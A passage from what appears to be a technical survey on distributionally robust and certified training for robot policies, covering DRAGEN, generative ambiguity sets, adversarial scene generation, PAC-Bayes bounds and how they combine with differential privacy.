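Unlike private training, Wasserstein training is designed for a changed distribution. But if most of the distributions in the ball could never occur, training makes the policy overly cautious and may improve its performance in a real kitchen very little. Ren and Majumdar say that an ambiguity set in robotics should contain realistic distributions that vary in features that matter for the task, such as the shape of a mug rather than its colour.

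For a robot that steers by camera, the simplest distance is the difference between pixel values, and it meets neither condition. Suppose each image is 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, and shows a white landmark of 50 pixels on a black background. Brightening or darkening every pixel by 0.01, which nobody would notice, moves an image by a Euclidean distance of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. Moving the landmark to a place it didn't overlap before changes 100 pixels by 1 each, a distance of √100 = 10. A ball of radius 1 therefore allows faint noise on every image, but the landmark can move in only one image in ten. Raising the radius to 10 allows the landmark to move in every image, but also allows noise ten times as strong on every pixel.

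Neural networks can react sharply to faint noise, so a search for the worst-case distribution often finds such noise. The trained policy then tolerates noise but may still fail when the landmark moves.

Realistic changes can also be very damaging. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) presents a system that searches for small, plausible changes to an object's shape that make a policy fail. On a real robot, some of these shapes made policies fail that could handle the original object. A good distance would put such shapes close to the training objects and pixel noise far away.

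### How DRAGEN generates harder environments

Ren and Majumdar's method, DRAGEN, uses the training environments to learn a distance between environments. It does this with an autoencoder, in which one neural network (the encoder) compresses an environment into a short list of numbers and another (the decoder) rebuilds the environment from that list. The possible lists form the latent space, which has 16 dimensions for the backdrops in the pendulum task and 128 for objects to grasp. Small changes to the list tend to produce another plausible backdrop or object, whereas small changes to the pixels mostly produce noise.

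DRAGEN repeats the following loop 30 times:

1. It runs the current policy in each training environment and records the cost.
2. It trains the autoencoder together with a cost predictor, a small network that estimates the cost from an environment's position in the latent space.
3. It starts from the positions of existing environments and moves them in the direction that raises the predicted cost fastest.
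4. It decodes the new positions into environments and adds them to the training set.
5. It trains the policy further on the larger set.

For mugs, the third step might lead to smaller openings, which the decoder then turns into complete mugs. In the pendulum task, early rounds changed the colours and positions of the landmarks. As the policy learned to ignore colour, colour stopped affecting the cost, and later rounds changed only the landmarks' position and size.

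The second step minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

L = L_rec + α₁L_pred + α₂L_Lip + α₃L_norm.

L_rec measures the decoder's error in reconstructing the environments, and L_pred measures the error in the predicted cost. L_Lip keeps an upper bound on the predictor's Lipschitz constant near 0.04, so environments with very different predicted costs must lie far apart. L_norm keeps the latent positions close to zero. Without it, the autoencoder could satisfy the Lipschitz limit by stretching the whole latent space. For example, multiplying every coordinate by ten divides the predictor's slope by ten and changes nothing else.

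In theory, the search in the third step maximises predicted cost minus a penalty on distance, as in the dual problem for Wasserstein balls. In practice, DRAGEN moves each environment until its predicted cost has risen by a fixed share of the range of costs seen so far, 20% for the pendulum and 10% for grasping.

If costs range from 0 to 1, a 20% target moves an environment 5 latent units where the slope is 0.04 and 20 units where it is 0.01. A true Wasserstein adversary would instead use its limited distance where the cost rises fastest. The target rule makes every new environment moderately harder, but the resulting set is no longer a Wasserstein ball with a chosen radius.

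The size of the target matters a lot. When Ren and Majumdar varied the target size on backdrops showing the digit 6, the reward on shifted images was 0.79 with a target of 5%, 0.78 with 10%, 0.84 with 20%, 0.65 with 40% and 0.51 with 50%. With large targets, the generated backdrops were too difficult and training became unstable. An engineer with no data from the new setting has no such test scores for choosing a target.

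### Results in simulation

Ren and Majumdar tested the pendulum policies on four shifted sets of backdrops and averaged the rewards over ten training runs.

| Landmarks | DRAGEN | Gaussian noise added to images | No augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.858 | 0.892 | 0.892 |
| Closer to the centre | 0.432 | 0.357 | 0.359 |
| Farther from the centre | 0.577 | 0.499 | 0.517 |
| Smaller | 0.761 | 0.699 | 0.714 |
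| Larger | 0.740 | 0.681 | 0.669 |

DRAGEN had the highest reward on every shifted set, while pixel noise hardly helped, as expected from the argument about distances. But DRAGEN recovered only 14% of the reward that the ordinary policy lost when landmarks moved closer to the centre, and 32% when they grew larger. It also lost 0.034 of reward on unshifted backdrops. DRAGEN would therefore have a higher average reward than the ordinary policy only if at least 32% to 42% of the backdrops in use were shifted, depending on the kind of shift.

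In another version of the task, the backdrops were handwritten digits. Ren and Majumdar trained on digits from MNIST and tested on digits from USPS, which has more cursive handwriting. The table shows the rewards for four of the seven digits. Perlin noise is a smooth, cloud-like random pattern.

| Method | Digit 2 | Digit 3 | Digit 7 | Digit 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAGEN | 0.608 | 0.787 | 0.841 | 0.793 |
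| DRAGEN without the Lipschitz limit | 0.519 | 0.771 | 0.782 | 0.654 |
| DRAGEN without the norm penalty | 0.532 | 0.762 | 0.792 | 0.735 |
| Perlin noise | 0.540 | 0.797 | 0.814 | 0.732 |
| No augmentation | 0.551 | 0.761 | 0.803 | 0.724 |

On three of these four digits, augmenting with backdrops generated without the Lipschitz limit produced a worse policy than no augmentation. An autoencoder alone is therefore not enough, and the gain depends on arranging the latent space by cost. Perlin noise did slightly better than DRAGEN on digit 3, perhaps because its patterns happen to alter white strokes on a black background usefully. When Ren and Majumdar coloured the backgrounds, DRAGEN scored 0.715 on that digit and Perlin noise scored 0.627.

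On photorealistic street scenes, DRAGEN only matched the best kind of added noise in rainy weather, though it did better in evening light. Ren and Majumdar attribute the weak result to their simple autoencoder and to having only 270 training images.

### The grasping test on a real arm

For grasping, the environments were three-dimensional objects. A cost based only on success or failure jumped between two values, which gave the cost predictor too little information, and the search produced few useful new shapes. Ren and Majumdar therefore scored each object by the lowest friction at which the policy could lift it. They tried ten levels of friction, which gave eleven possible costs.

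The experiments compared DRAGEN with a form of domain randomisation that joins random simple shapes into new objects. The policies trained on 255 objects from the 3DNet collection. The tests used other 3DNet categories, the ShapeNetCore collection, and 40 common objects that a real robot arm tried to lift. For the real objects, the table gives the range over three policies per method.

| Test objects | DRAGEN | Domain randomisation | No augmentation |
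|---|---|---|---|
| 3DNet, friction 0.3 as in training | 73.3% | 72.3% | 70.3% |
| 3DNet, friction 0.5 | 93.9% | 86.1% | 81.3% |
| ShapeNetCore, friction 0.3 | 50.8% | 47.1% | 50.5% |
| ShapeNetCore, friction 0.5 | 69.5% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| 40 real objects | 95–97.5% | 90% | 82.5–85% |

DRAGEN did best in every row, but its lead almost disappeared on ShapeNetCore, where all the policies did worst. We would expect this if a decoder can only vary the objects it was trained on, because those variations would help with related objects but not much with unfamiliar ones.

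The real-world result is encouraging but rests on few objects. The best DRAGEN policies failed only on a wooden cube almost as wide as the gripper, which no policy could grasp. The policies trained with domain randomisation failed on the cube and three other objects. If two policies were equally good, a 3 to 0 split on the objects where they differed would occur by chance one time in four. Testing three policies per method helps, but all of them were tested on the same 40 objects.

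The comparison also covers only one kind of domain randomisation. Randomly joined shapes do not look like household objects, and the policies trained on them had the lowest success even on the original training set. A randomiser that varied the height, width and handle of realistic mugs might have closed the gap.

### What the bound covers

Ren and Majumdar also prove a bound, which is the Lipschitz inequality applied to the cost predictor. For every distribution within distance ρ of the training data in the latent space,

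average predicted cost ≤ average predicted cost in training + 0.04ρ.

The bound applies to predicted cost because the true cost can jump when an object changes slightly, and it comes from a simulator with no usable gradient. If the true cost in the kitchen exceeds the prediction by e on average, then the true cost there is at most the right-hand side of the bound plus e. With a predicted cost of 0.05 in training and a distance of 5 units, that limit is 0.25 + e. An engineer can estimate e only by testing the policy on mugs from the kitchen, and the certificate was meant to make that testing unnecessary.

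The radius is also hard to interpret. DRAGEN retrains the latent space in every round, so a distance of 5 units may correspond to a different change in the mugs from one round to the next. Halving the Lipschitz limit and doubling all the distances would give the same bound. An engineer who knows how much mugs vary could compare that knowledge with a radius in millimetres, but not with a radius in this space.

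These limits affect the guarantee more than the method. DRAGEN can still produce useful training data when its bound implies little about the kitchen, and its results are best read as evidence that the data is useful.

### Ambiguity sets made of generative models

Generative models have improved greatly since 2021, and newer work gives them a larger role. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, drop the ball and let the generator itself define the set. Let P_θ be the distribution of samples from a generative model with parameters θ, and let J(θ) be its reconstruction loss, which is high when the model reproduces the training data badly. Their method, GAS-DRO, solves

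minimise over w the maximum over θ of E_{x∼P_θ}[f(w, x)], subject to J(θ) ≤ ε,

where w stands for the parameters of the predictor or policy and f for its loss. The adversary adjusts the generator to produce harder samples but must keep it good at reproducing the training data.

The main version of GAS-DRO uses a diffusion model, which creates a sample by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. GAS-DRO treats these steps as actions and adjusts them with PPO, using the predictor's loss as the reward. A penalty rises whenever J exceeds ε. After each search, GAS-DRO trains the predictor on the harder samples that the generator now produces.

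Wen and Yang prove that limiting J also limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the training distribution to the generator's. In this direction, the divergence penalises a generator for missing training data but allows it to produce new kinds of samples. The limit alone does not make those samples realistic, because a generator that copies the training distribution 90% of the time and produces nonsense otherwise has a divergence of at most −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. In practice, the new samples stay plausible because the generator starts from a model of real data and changes only a little.

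Wen and Yang also show that if a generator's limited range means it can only come within Wasserstein distance Γ of the true worst distribution, the search may underestimate the worst loss by up to LΓ, where L is the loss's Lipschitz constant with respect to the data. DRAGEN has a similar problem with mugs that have handles if none of its training mugs has one.

Their main experiment forecasts the carbon intensity of electricity. They trained all methods on data from California for 2023 and 2024 and tested them on other years and regions, including Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. The table gives the mean squared error over 14 test sets.

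| Method | Average error | Error on the worst test set |
|---|---|---|
| GAS-DRO | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |
| DRAGEN | 0.0230 | 0.0681 |
| Extra data from a diffusion model, no adversary | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
| Kullback–Leibler ball | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Wasserstein ball around the raw data | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |

Realism and the search for hard cases both helped. Extra realistic data with no adversary reduced the error more than a Wasserstein ball around the raw data did, and adding an adversary to the diffusion model cut the average error by another 40%. The gain did not depend on the diffusion model, since a version of GAS-DRO with a simpler generator had an average error of 0.0168. The diffusion model took almost four times as long to train as the simpler generator.

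DRAGEN did less well in the second experiment, which tested small classifiers trained on MNIST digits on USPS digits. They recognised 71.8% of the USPS digits with GAS-DRO, 65.5% with a Wasserstein ball in pixel space, 64.1% with DRAGEN and 60.2% with ordinary training. The images had only 14 by 14 pixels, so pixel distance may be less misleading for them than for images from a robot's camera. Neither experiment involved a robot, and Wen and Yang adapted DRAGEN to both tasks themselves. *3D-Learning* (2026) uses a similar set of diffusion models to train predictors whose forecasts are used in a later decision, which also differs from robot control.

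### Plausible adversaries for robots

The closest recent test on robots limits disturbances at each step instead of generating whole environments. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) starts from a world model, a network that predicts in a latent space how a scene will change after each action. Its method, LUCID, lets an adversary alter the prediction, but the new prediction must stay within a Kullback–Leibler radius of the original, and the resulting state must resemble the training data according to a separate detector. Predictions within this radius can reach new states because the model already assigns some probability to many outcomes.

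LUCID sets the radius from data. For each held-out run, Seo and Bajcsy find the largest divergence between what the model predicted and what happened. They choose a radius that covers about 99% of these runs. They test this radius on a simulated car that has to avoid an obstacle while random forces push it sideways. For this problem, they can compute which states are truly unsafe.

| Ambiguity set | Safe states wrongly marked unsafe | Unsafe states wrongly marked safe |
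|---|---|---|
| LUCID | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Half the radius | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Twice the radius | 73.3% | 0.7% |
| No check for implausible states | 75.9% | 0% |
| Euclidean distance in the latent space | 0.1% | 25.0% |

Changing the radius by a factor of two was enough to turn a useful controller into one that either took too many risks or treated almost everything as unsafe. Euclidean distance, which DRAGEN uses, missed a quarter of the unsafe states even with a calibrated radius, though the latent space in this test was not shaped by a cost predictor.

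The plausibility check mattered just as much for a simulated arm that had to slide one block onto another with unknown friction and mass. One policy succeeded in 44% of runs on its own and in 73% when LUCID could override its actions. Without the check, LUCID predicted that blocks would fall in impossible ways and intervened so much that the arm never succeeded.

Seo and Bajcsy then had a real arm slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, with tape on the spatula to vary the friction. LUCID reduced failures from 44% to 13% when used as a safeguard, and raised success from 35% to 70% when used to choose among actions that a policy proposed. These gains are larger than DRAGEN's, but the calibration data can contain this kind of variation. The coverage guarantee assumes that new runs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, so it does not extend to a new kitchen with a different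 kind of spatula.

Another way to keep scenes realistic is to search over the settings of a physics simulator. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varies 25 settings, including object positions, camera pose and lighting. Its method, Q-DEG, searches for varied scenes in which a policy often fails. It repairs scenes that no longer match the instruction, for example by moving a bowl back next to the plate, and then trains the policy on its own successes. The table shows success rates on held-out scenes made by random changes to the standard settings, so the test does not favour Q-DEG.

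| Policy | Before | After training on random scenes | After training on Q-DEG scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀-fast | 29.2% | 39.4% | 48.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.3% | 82.3% | 78.1% |
| π₀.₅ | 77.4% | 78.0% | 88.1% |

Q-DEG beat randomisation for two of the three policies. With Q-DEG, success on the standard tasks fell by 2 to 7 percentage points, a smaller loss than with random scenes for π₀-fast and π₀.₅ but a slightly larger one for OpenVLA-OFT. When Zhao and colleagues drew settings evenly from the whole valid range, most scenes were too hard to learn from. Of 800 scenes, π₀.₅ had a mix of successes and failures in about 179, and π₀-fast in none.

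Q-DEG discards scenes in which the policy fails all four attempts. This keeps training productive, but a scene that the current policy cannot handle can still be common in kitchens. *ADEPT* (Yu, Xu and Liu, 2025) makes a similar choice for off-road robots. It blends existing terrains with a diffusion model, giving most weight to those where the policy's success rate is near a desired level. Both methods, like DRAGEN's target rule, aim for a useful level of difficulty, so success in training does not certify the policy against the worst realistic case.

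In related research on self-driving cars, *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) judged diffusion models too slow to generate new traffic scenes while a driving policy trains. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) first trains a diffusion model on realistic traffic, then uses reinforcement learning to make it add a road user that creates danger.

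### Measuring the distance to the new setting

Better generators make unrealistic scenes rarer, but an engineer still has to check whether the Wasserstein ball contains the kitchen's data distribution. This requires measuring the distance between training and deployment data and comparing it with the radius used in training.

Wen and Yang come closest to doing this. They report Wasserstein distances of 0.024 to 0.305 from their training data to the 14 test sets, and they tuned the radius of the ball around the raw data to 0.3. If both figures use the same scale, the ball contained 13 of the 14 test distributions and nearly reached the last. Training with this ball still gave the smallest improvement of any robust method, which suggests that the worst distributions in the ball were unlike the real ones. Distance also predicted difficulty only roughly, since its correlation with the error of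 ordinary training was about 0.78 and the most distant test set was not the hardest.

For a robot, the engineer could scan mugs from several kitchens and compute each kitchen's distance from the training mugs. The distance between two random halves of the training set gives a baseline, because samples differ a little even when nothing has changed. The engineer should also compare failure rates. Suppose a policy fails on 5% of training mugs and on 8% of mugs from a kitchen 3 millimetres away, while the worst distribution within 3 millimetres gives a failure rate of 40%. The ball covers the kitchen, but the policy has given up performance to prepare for a far harsher distribution. For robots that rely on cameras, *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) offers a first check that takes less effort. It edits a robot's images to show a named change, such as a new object on the table, and uses anomaly detection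 to predict how much the policy's performance will drop.

The engineer could add mugs from an already scanned kitchen to the training set, so a measured radius is more useful for kitchens that nobody has visited. If the engineer measures the Wasserstein distance for each of 20 kitchens and uses the largest as the radius, the next kitchen will fall within it with a probability of at least 20/21, or about 95%, provided that all 21 are a random sample of the kitchens where the robot will work.

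## Whether a guarantee can be computed for a real robot, and whether the methods combine

An engineer who knows the distance ρ from the training distribution to the next kitchen still has only a sample of the training distribution. Suppose a gripper fails on 5% of its 200 training mugs. It may fail on 8% of all mugs from the same source, because training fitted the policy to those 200, and on even more in the kitchen. A useful certificate has to cover both increases, but adding ρ times the Lipschitz constant of the cost covers only the second.

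### From a sample of environments to new ones

PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") covers the step from the sample to its source. It applies to randomised controllers. Before looking at the data, the engineer fixes a prior q₀, which is a probability distribution over policies. Training then produces another distribution q, and the robot draws a policy from q for each run. *PAC-Bayes Control*, which Majumdar and Goldstein published in 2018 and Majumdar, Farid and Sonar extended in 2020, brought the theory to robots. If the cost of a run lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training environments, every q satisfies

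expected cost in new environments ≤ average training cost + √[(KL(q ‖ q₀) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)].

Here δ is the probability of drawing a misleading training sample and is unrelated to the δ of differential privacy. The KL divergence measures how far training has moved q from the prior, so the penalty is larger when q moves further to fit the training mugs. The inequality holds for all q at once, so the engineer can choose q after seeing the data and even train by minimising the right-hand side. It gives no guarantee for a single neural network, because the divergence of one exact setting of the weights from a continuous prior is infinite.

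With 50 candidate controllers, equal prior weights and δ = 0.01, the divergence is at most ln 50, or 3.9. The penalty is then at most 0.24 for 100 training environments and 0.08 for 1,000. In a simulated test with 50 controllers, a wheeled robot with a depth sensor had to drive among 20 to 40 cylinders, with a cost of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The certificates in the table come from a tighter form of the bound, and the measured rates come from 100,000 new environments.

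| Training environments | Certified collision rate | Measured collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

The calculation needs no model of the robot, only the ability to run a policy in each training environment, and the function that scores the policy may be discontinuous. This makes it usable for neural networks that process images. In the 2020 version of *PAC-Bayes Control*, a simulated arm learned to grasp from depth images of 2,000 objects. The guaranteed success rate on new objects was at least 70.6%, and the arm lifted 82.0% of 1,000 new ones. The same network trained without the penalty lifted 78.0%. *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (Ren, Veer and Majumdar, 2021) extended the approach to policies that copy an expert, and *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using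 Motion Primitives* (Veer and Majumdar, 2021) extended it to deep networks that plan from camera images.

The 2020 version also includes a real robot, a 75-gram drone that had to fly between cylinders for five seconds. Its policy was trained in 1,000 simulated environments, with a certificate that guaranteed success in 88.6% of new ones, and the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights. That record is compatible with any true success rate from about 68% to 99%, so it barely tests the certificate. The drone carried no obstacle sensor. Instead, a computer used positions from a motion-capture system to calculate what a depth sensor would have measured, so the flights tested the simulated dynamics much more than the simulated sensing.

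A simpler way to certify a policy is to test it on environments kept out of training. At the same 99% confidence, success on 82.0% of 1,000 unseen objects supports a true success rate of at least 77%, above the 70.6% from PAC-Bayes. But PAC-Bayes can use every object for both training and certification, which matters when a laboratory has 100 objects and can't set half of them aside for testing.

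### Adding a shift to the bound

Both kinds of certificate assume that new environments come from the same distribution as the training ones. *PAC-Bayes Control* extends the guarantee to any deployment distribution within a chosen KL divergence of the training distribution. In its test, the deployment cylinders were on average 11 centimetres larger in radius than the training cylinders, a KL divergence of 0.082. With 5,000 training environments, the robust certificate was a collision rate of at most 19.7%, and the measured rate was 8.2%. The ordinary certificate for the smaller cylinders was 7.0%, which is too low for the larger ones, since even a policy trained directly on those had a collision rate of 7.9%. *PAC-Bayes Control* reports no result for an ordinary policy trained on the small cylinders and tested on the large ones, so it is unclear whether robust training improved the driving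 as well as the certificate.

The penalty for a KL shift ignores how sensitive a policy is, so Herceg and Antunes use a Wasserstein radius instead. Let K be a controller, P the true training distribution and L(K) the Lipschitz constant of K's cost with respect to the environment. With probability at least 1 − δ over the n training samples, every distribution q over controllers satisfies

E[worst expected cost of K within distance ρ of P] ≤ E[average training cost of K + ρ · L(K)] + √[2 · E[σ(K)²] · (KL(q ‖ q₀) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1)],

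where each E averages over controllers K drawn from q.

The engineer observes the average training cost. The term ρ · L(K) is the Lipschitz penalty for the shift. The square root is the complexity term, which accounts for having seen only n samples. It includes σ(K), which describes how widely the cost of K varies from run to run. The cost must be sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ(K). For σ = 0.1, a divergence of 5, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the complexity term is about 0.017.

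The proof combines two known results. For any fixed controller, the Lipschitz inequality bounds the worst cost in the ball by the expected cost under P plus ρ · L(K), and the inequality still holds after averaging over q. A PAC-Bayes theorem from 2024 then bounds the expected cost under P by the average training cost plus the complexity term. Only the PAC-Bayes step can fail, so the bound holds with probability 1 − δ.

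The 2024 theorem matters because control costs often have no upper limit. A drone that drifts away can accumulate any amount of squared error, and capping the cost would hide the difference between bad runs and terrible ones. Earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for unlimited costs used a single σ for all controllers, set by the worst controller in the class. The 2024 theorem averages σ(K) over controllers, weighted by q, so the complexity term shrinks as training shifts q toward steadier controllers.

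### Why linear systems make the bound computable

Using the bound requires numbers for L(K) and σ(K), and for linear systems both can be computed from one matrix. Let the state follow x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + w_k, and collect the initial state and all the disturbances of a run in one vector w. Under a linear controller, every state and control is a linear function of w, so the weighted states and controls form a vector Mw, where the matrix M describes the robot and its controller together. Herceg and Antunes take the length of Mw as the cost and optimise M directly, using a method called system level synthesis. In this method, a matrix can be produced by some controller exactly when it satisfies a set of linear equations.

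The operator norm ‖M‖ is the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector. Changing the disturbances by a distance d changes the cost by at most ‖M‖ · d, so L = ‖M‖. The value of σ is ‖MΣ^{1/2}‖ if the disturbances are Gaussian with covariance Σ, and ‖M‖ · R/2 if their total length never exceeds R. A controller that damps disturbances well therefore has a smaller penalty for the shift and a smaller complexity term.

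This changes the choice of controller for the one-step cart. The cart starts at x and ends at x + u + w, and the controller sets u = −kx. The cost is the square root of the sum of u² and the squared final position. Let x and w be independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The table leaves out the complexity term.

| Strength of response k | Average cost | Norm of M | Bound at ρ = 0.5 | Bound at ρ = 2 |
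|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.03 | 1.21 | 1.63 | 3.45 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 3.25 |

The controller with k = 0.35 has nearly the lowest possible average cost, while k = 1 gives the smallest possible norm. For large shifts, the controller with k = 1 has the better bound. Its complexity term is also 17% smaller for the same divergence from the prior.

Herceg and Antunes tested their method in simulation on a double integrator, a system with a position and a velocity in which the control changes the velocity. Each run lasted 10 steps, and each component of the disturbance vector had a standard deviation of 0.02. They fitted one distribution over controllers with ρ = 0 and another with ρ = 0.08, then shifted the mean of the disturbances. The ordinary bound was too low at every sample size, while the robust bound held. The robust controllers had a lower cost under the shift.

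The shift was large for this system. The vector of disturbances has 22 components and a typical length of 0.02 × √22, or 0.094, so a radius of 0.08 allows a constant push nearly as strong as the random disturbances. But Herceg and Antunes chose a shift inside the ball, where the theorem already guarantees the bound with 95% probability. The test confirms that the ordinary bound can fail badly under such a shift and that the robust bound is tight enough to be informative. It can't show whether a real robot's disturbances would stay inside the ball.

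Several obstacles remain before a robot with a camera could use the bound. The general theorem allows nonlinear dynamics and neural networks, but there is no known convenient formula for L(K) in those cases. If small differences can grow by 20% per step, the only safe value after 100 steps is 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million. For images, L(K) depends on how the distance between pictures is measured, and the usual pixel distance suits robot tasks poorly. The method also assumes that A and B are exactly right, but simulators often get the robot's mass or friction wrong. Herceg and Antunes leave model errors and squared costs to future work, and they report no hardware tests.

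Even for linear systems, the formula for σ requires the covariance of the disturbances or a limit on their length, and estimating either from the same data adds an error that the theorem doesn't account for. Herceg and Antunes estimate the averages over q from 24 randomly drawn controllers. A strict certificate would also need a margin for the resulting sampling error, like the one *PAC-Bayes Control* adds after drawing 30,000 controllers in one of its obstacle tests.

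A cruder certificate, based on total variation distance, can already be computed for a grasping network without a Lipschitz constant. If the distribution of objects in use is within 0.1 of the training distribution by this measure, the guaranteed success rate falls from 70.6% to 60.6%.

### How large the ball should be

In most Wasserstein methods, the ball surrounds the training sample, so its radius ρ may have to cover both the sampling error and the future shift. Herceg and Antunes center the ball on the true training distribution instead. The complexity term then covers the sampling error, and ρ can be set for the shift alone.

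Early theory set ρ large enough for the ball around the sample to contain the true distribution with high probability. In d dimensions, with d above 2, the required radius shrinks only as n^(−1/d), because a sample needs very many points to come close to every part of a high-dimensional space. Halving the radius takes 8 times as much data in three dimensions, and 2²² times as much (about 4 million) for the 22 components of the double-integrator test.

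*Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) proves that a radius proportional to 1/√n is enough for a broad class of smooth costs. For every policy that training might choose, the ball only has to contain some distribution under which the policy's cost is at least as high as its true cost, even if the true distribution lies outside the ball. This requires far less data than ensuring that the ball contains the true distribution, because the possible policies form a much smaller family than the ways two distributions can differ.

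Their theorem also shows how a larger radius can cover both sampling error and distribution shift. Let ρₙ be the part of the radius needed to cover sampling error, which is proportional to 1/√n. A ball of radius ρ around the sample then covers every deployment distribution within √(ρ(ρ − ρₙ)) of the true one, measured by a version of the distance based on squared displacements. If ρ is 5 millimetres and ρₙ is 1 millimetre, the ball covers shifts of up to 4.5 millimetres. Four times as much data halves ρₙ and raises this limit to 4.7 millimetres.

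The radius also has an upper limit, which Azizian and colleagues call the critical radius. Beyond it, the worst distribution for some policy puts every run in the highest-cost environment, and the certificate just equals that policy's highest possible cost. For a drone that always passes 5 centimetres from a wall, a radius of 5 centimetres lets the adversary push every run into the wall.

The 1/√n rate gives little indication of how much data a given robot needs, because the constants can be huge. Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, extend the result to cost functions with kinks, including those of ReLU networks, and state the constants, which depend on the highest cost, the richness of the policy class, the critical radius and a quantity describing the geometry of the worst case. If all four equal 1 and δ is 0.05,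 the theorem requires about 2.6 million training samples. For typical models, the measure of richness grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so a real network would need far more. Le and Malick estimate the geometric quantity only for linear models.

Collecting more training data reduces the sampling error but cannot reveal the future shift. If two households buy the same robot, one household's mugs might be 2 millimetres narrower than the training mugs and the other's 20 millimetres narrower. The training data are identical, so any formula that computes ρ from them gives both households the same radius. Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, fails for the same reason. It selects a radius that suits the sampling error, and that radius shrinks towards zero as the data grow.

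In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) analyse what an engineer gains from partial knowledge of the shift. They bound a policy's extra loss in deployment, compared with the best policy for that setting, by a sum of terms. One term, the Lipschitz constant times the distance from the ball to the deployment distribution, falls as the ball's radius grows. Another, a penalty for caution, rises with the radius, so the best radius depends on the actual shift. Citing earlier work, Li and colleagues add that reliable learning under arbitrary, unknown shifts is generally impossible.

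In robust satisficing, an alternative to DRO, the designer sets the highest acceptable average training cost instead of a radius. Among the policies within that limit, the method finds the one whose cost rises most slowly with distance from the training data. Suppose one controller has an average cost of 1.0 and a slope of 5 per centimetre, and another has a cost of 1.2 and a slope of 2. A designer who accepts 1.1 gets the first controller, and one who accepts 1.2 gets the second. In theory and inventory simulations, Li and colleagues found that DRO did better when they knew the size of the shift but not its direction. Satisficing could do better when they knew the direction but badly underestimated the size. A robot's buyer may find it easier to name an acceptable failure rate than a Wasserstein radius.

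Engineers can also use the certificate to calculate the largest shift for which it guarantees an acceptable cost. Suppose the average training cost is 0.05, the complexity term is 0.05, the Lipschitz constant is 0.1 per centimetre and the highest acceptable cost is 0.2. The certificate then holds for shifts of up to (0.2 − 0.05 − 0.05)/0.1, or 1 centimetre. Someone who knows the kitchens, or the supplier's manufacturing tolerances, can judge whether a shift of 1 centimetre is plausible. That judgement still comes from outside the training data, but it concerns a measurable quantity.

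### One distribution over controllers with both guarantees

PAC-Bayes bounds are closely related to DP. A common linear form of the bound, for costs between 0 and 1 and a number λ that the engineer fixes in advance, is

expected cost ≤ average training cost + (KL(q ‖ q₀) + ln(1/δ))/λ + λ/(8n).

The q that minimises the right-hand side weights each policy π by q₀(π) · e^{−λĈ(π)}, where Ĉ(π) is the policy's average training cost. This is a Gibbs distribution over whole policies instead of single actions. Replacing one of the n training environments changes Ĉ(π) by at most 1/n for every policy, so drawing a policy from q satisfies DP with ε = 2λ/n and δ = 0, by the same reasoning as for the Gibbs policy over actions.

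For 50 controllers, 1,000 training environments and a 1% chance of a misleading sample, λ = 260 makes the PAC-Bayes penalty at most 0.065. It also gives ε = 0.52, so one corrupted training environment can raise the probability of drawing a bad controller by a factor of at most 1.7. With more data, the best λ grows as √n, and ε falls as 1/√n. With the same data, stronger privacy weakens the PAC-Bayes bound. Lowering λ to 26 reduces ε to 0.052 but raises the penalty to at least 0.18.

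Even ε = 0.52 offers almost no protection against a changed distribution. If the distribution shifts by 1% in total variation, the earlier limit on the change in the trained policies, tanh(nτε/2), is 0.99.

The Wasserstein penalty can fill this gap without weakening the privacy guarantee. If the engineer can calculate each controller's Lipschitz constant L(π) from a model of the robot, they can change the weights to q₀(π) · e^{−λ(Ĉ(π) + ρL(π))}. The added term does not depend on the dataset, so ε remains 2λ/n. Combining the Lipschitz inequality with the linear PAC-Bayes bound then gives a certified bound on the worst expected cost in a ball of radius ρ. In theory, a single distribution over controllers can therefore limit the effect of corrupted records and carry a guarantee that accounts for both sampling error and a shift of known size.

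This combination follows from the definitions but has strict requirements. Costs must be bounded and Lipschitz, so a collision cost must ramp up instead of jumping. The method must also sample exactly from the Gibbs distribution, which is easy for 50 controllers but infeasible for the weights of a large network. Approximate sampling can weaken the privacy guarantee. The guarantee also does not cover the controllers of Herceg and Antunes, because their costs can be unbounded and they fit a Gaussian distribution instead of the Gibbs one.

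For neural networks, an engineer could combine DP-SGD with the adversarial training of Sinha and colleagues. Their method perturbs each training sample using only that sample and the current network, so the gradient at the perturbed sample is still the contribution of one record. Clipping that gradient and adding the usual noise therefore gives the same ε as DP-SGD without adversarial training. The difficulty is accuracy, because harder samples tend to have larger gradients and clipping shortens those most. Clipping may therefore remove part of the benefit of adversarial training.

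### Existing methods that join privacy and robustness

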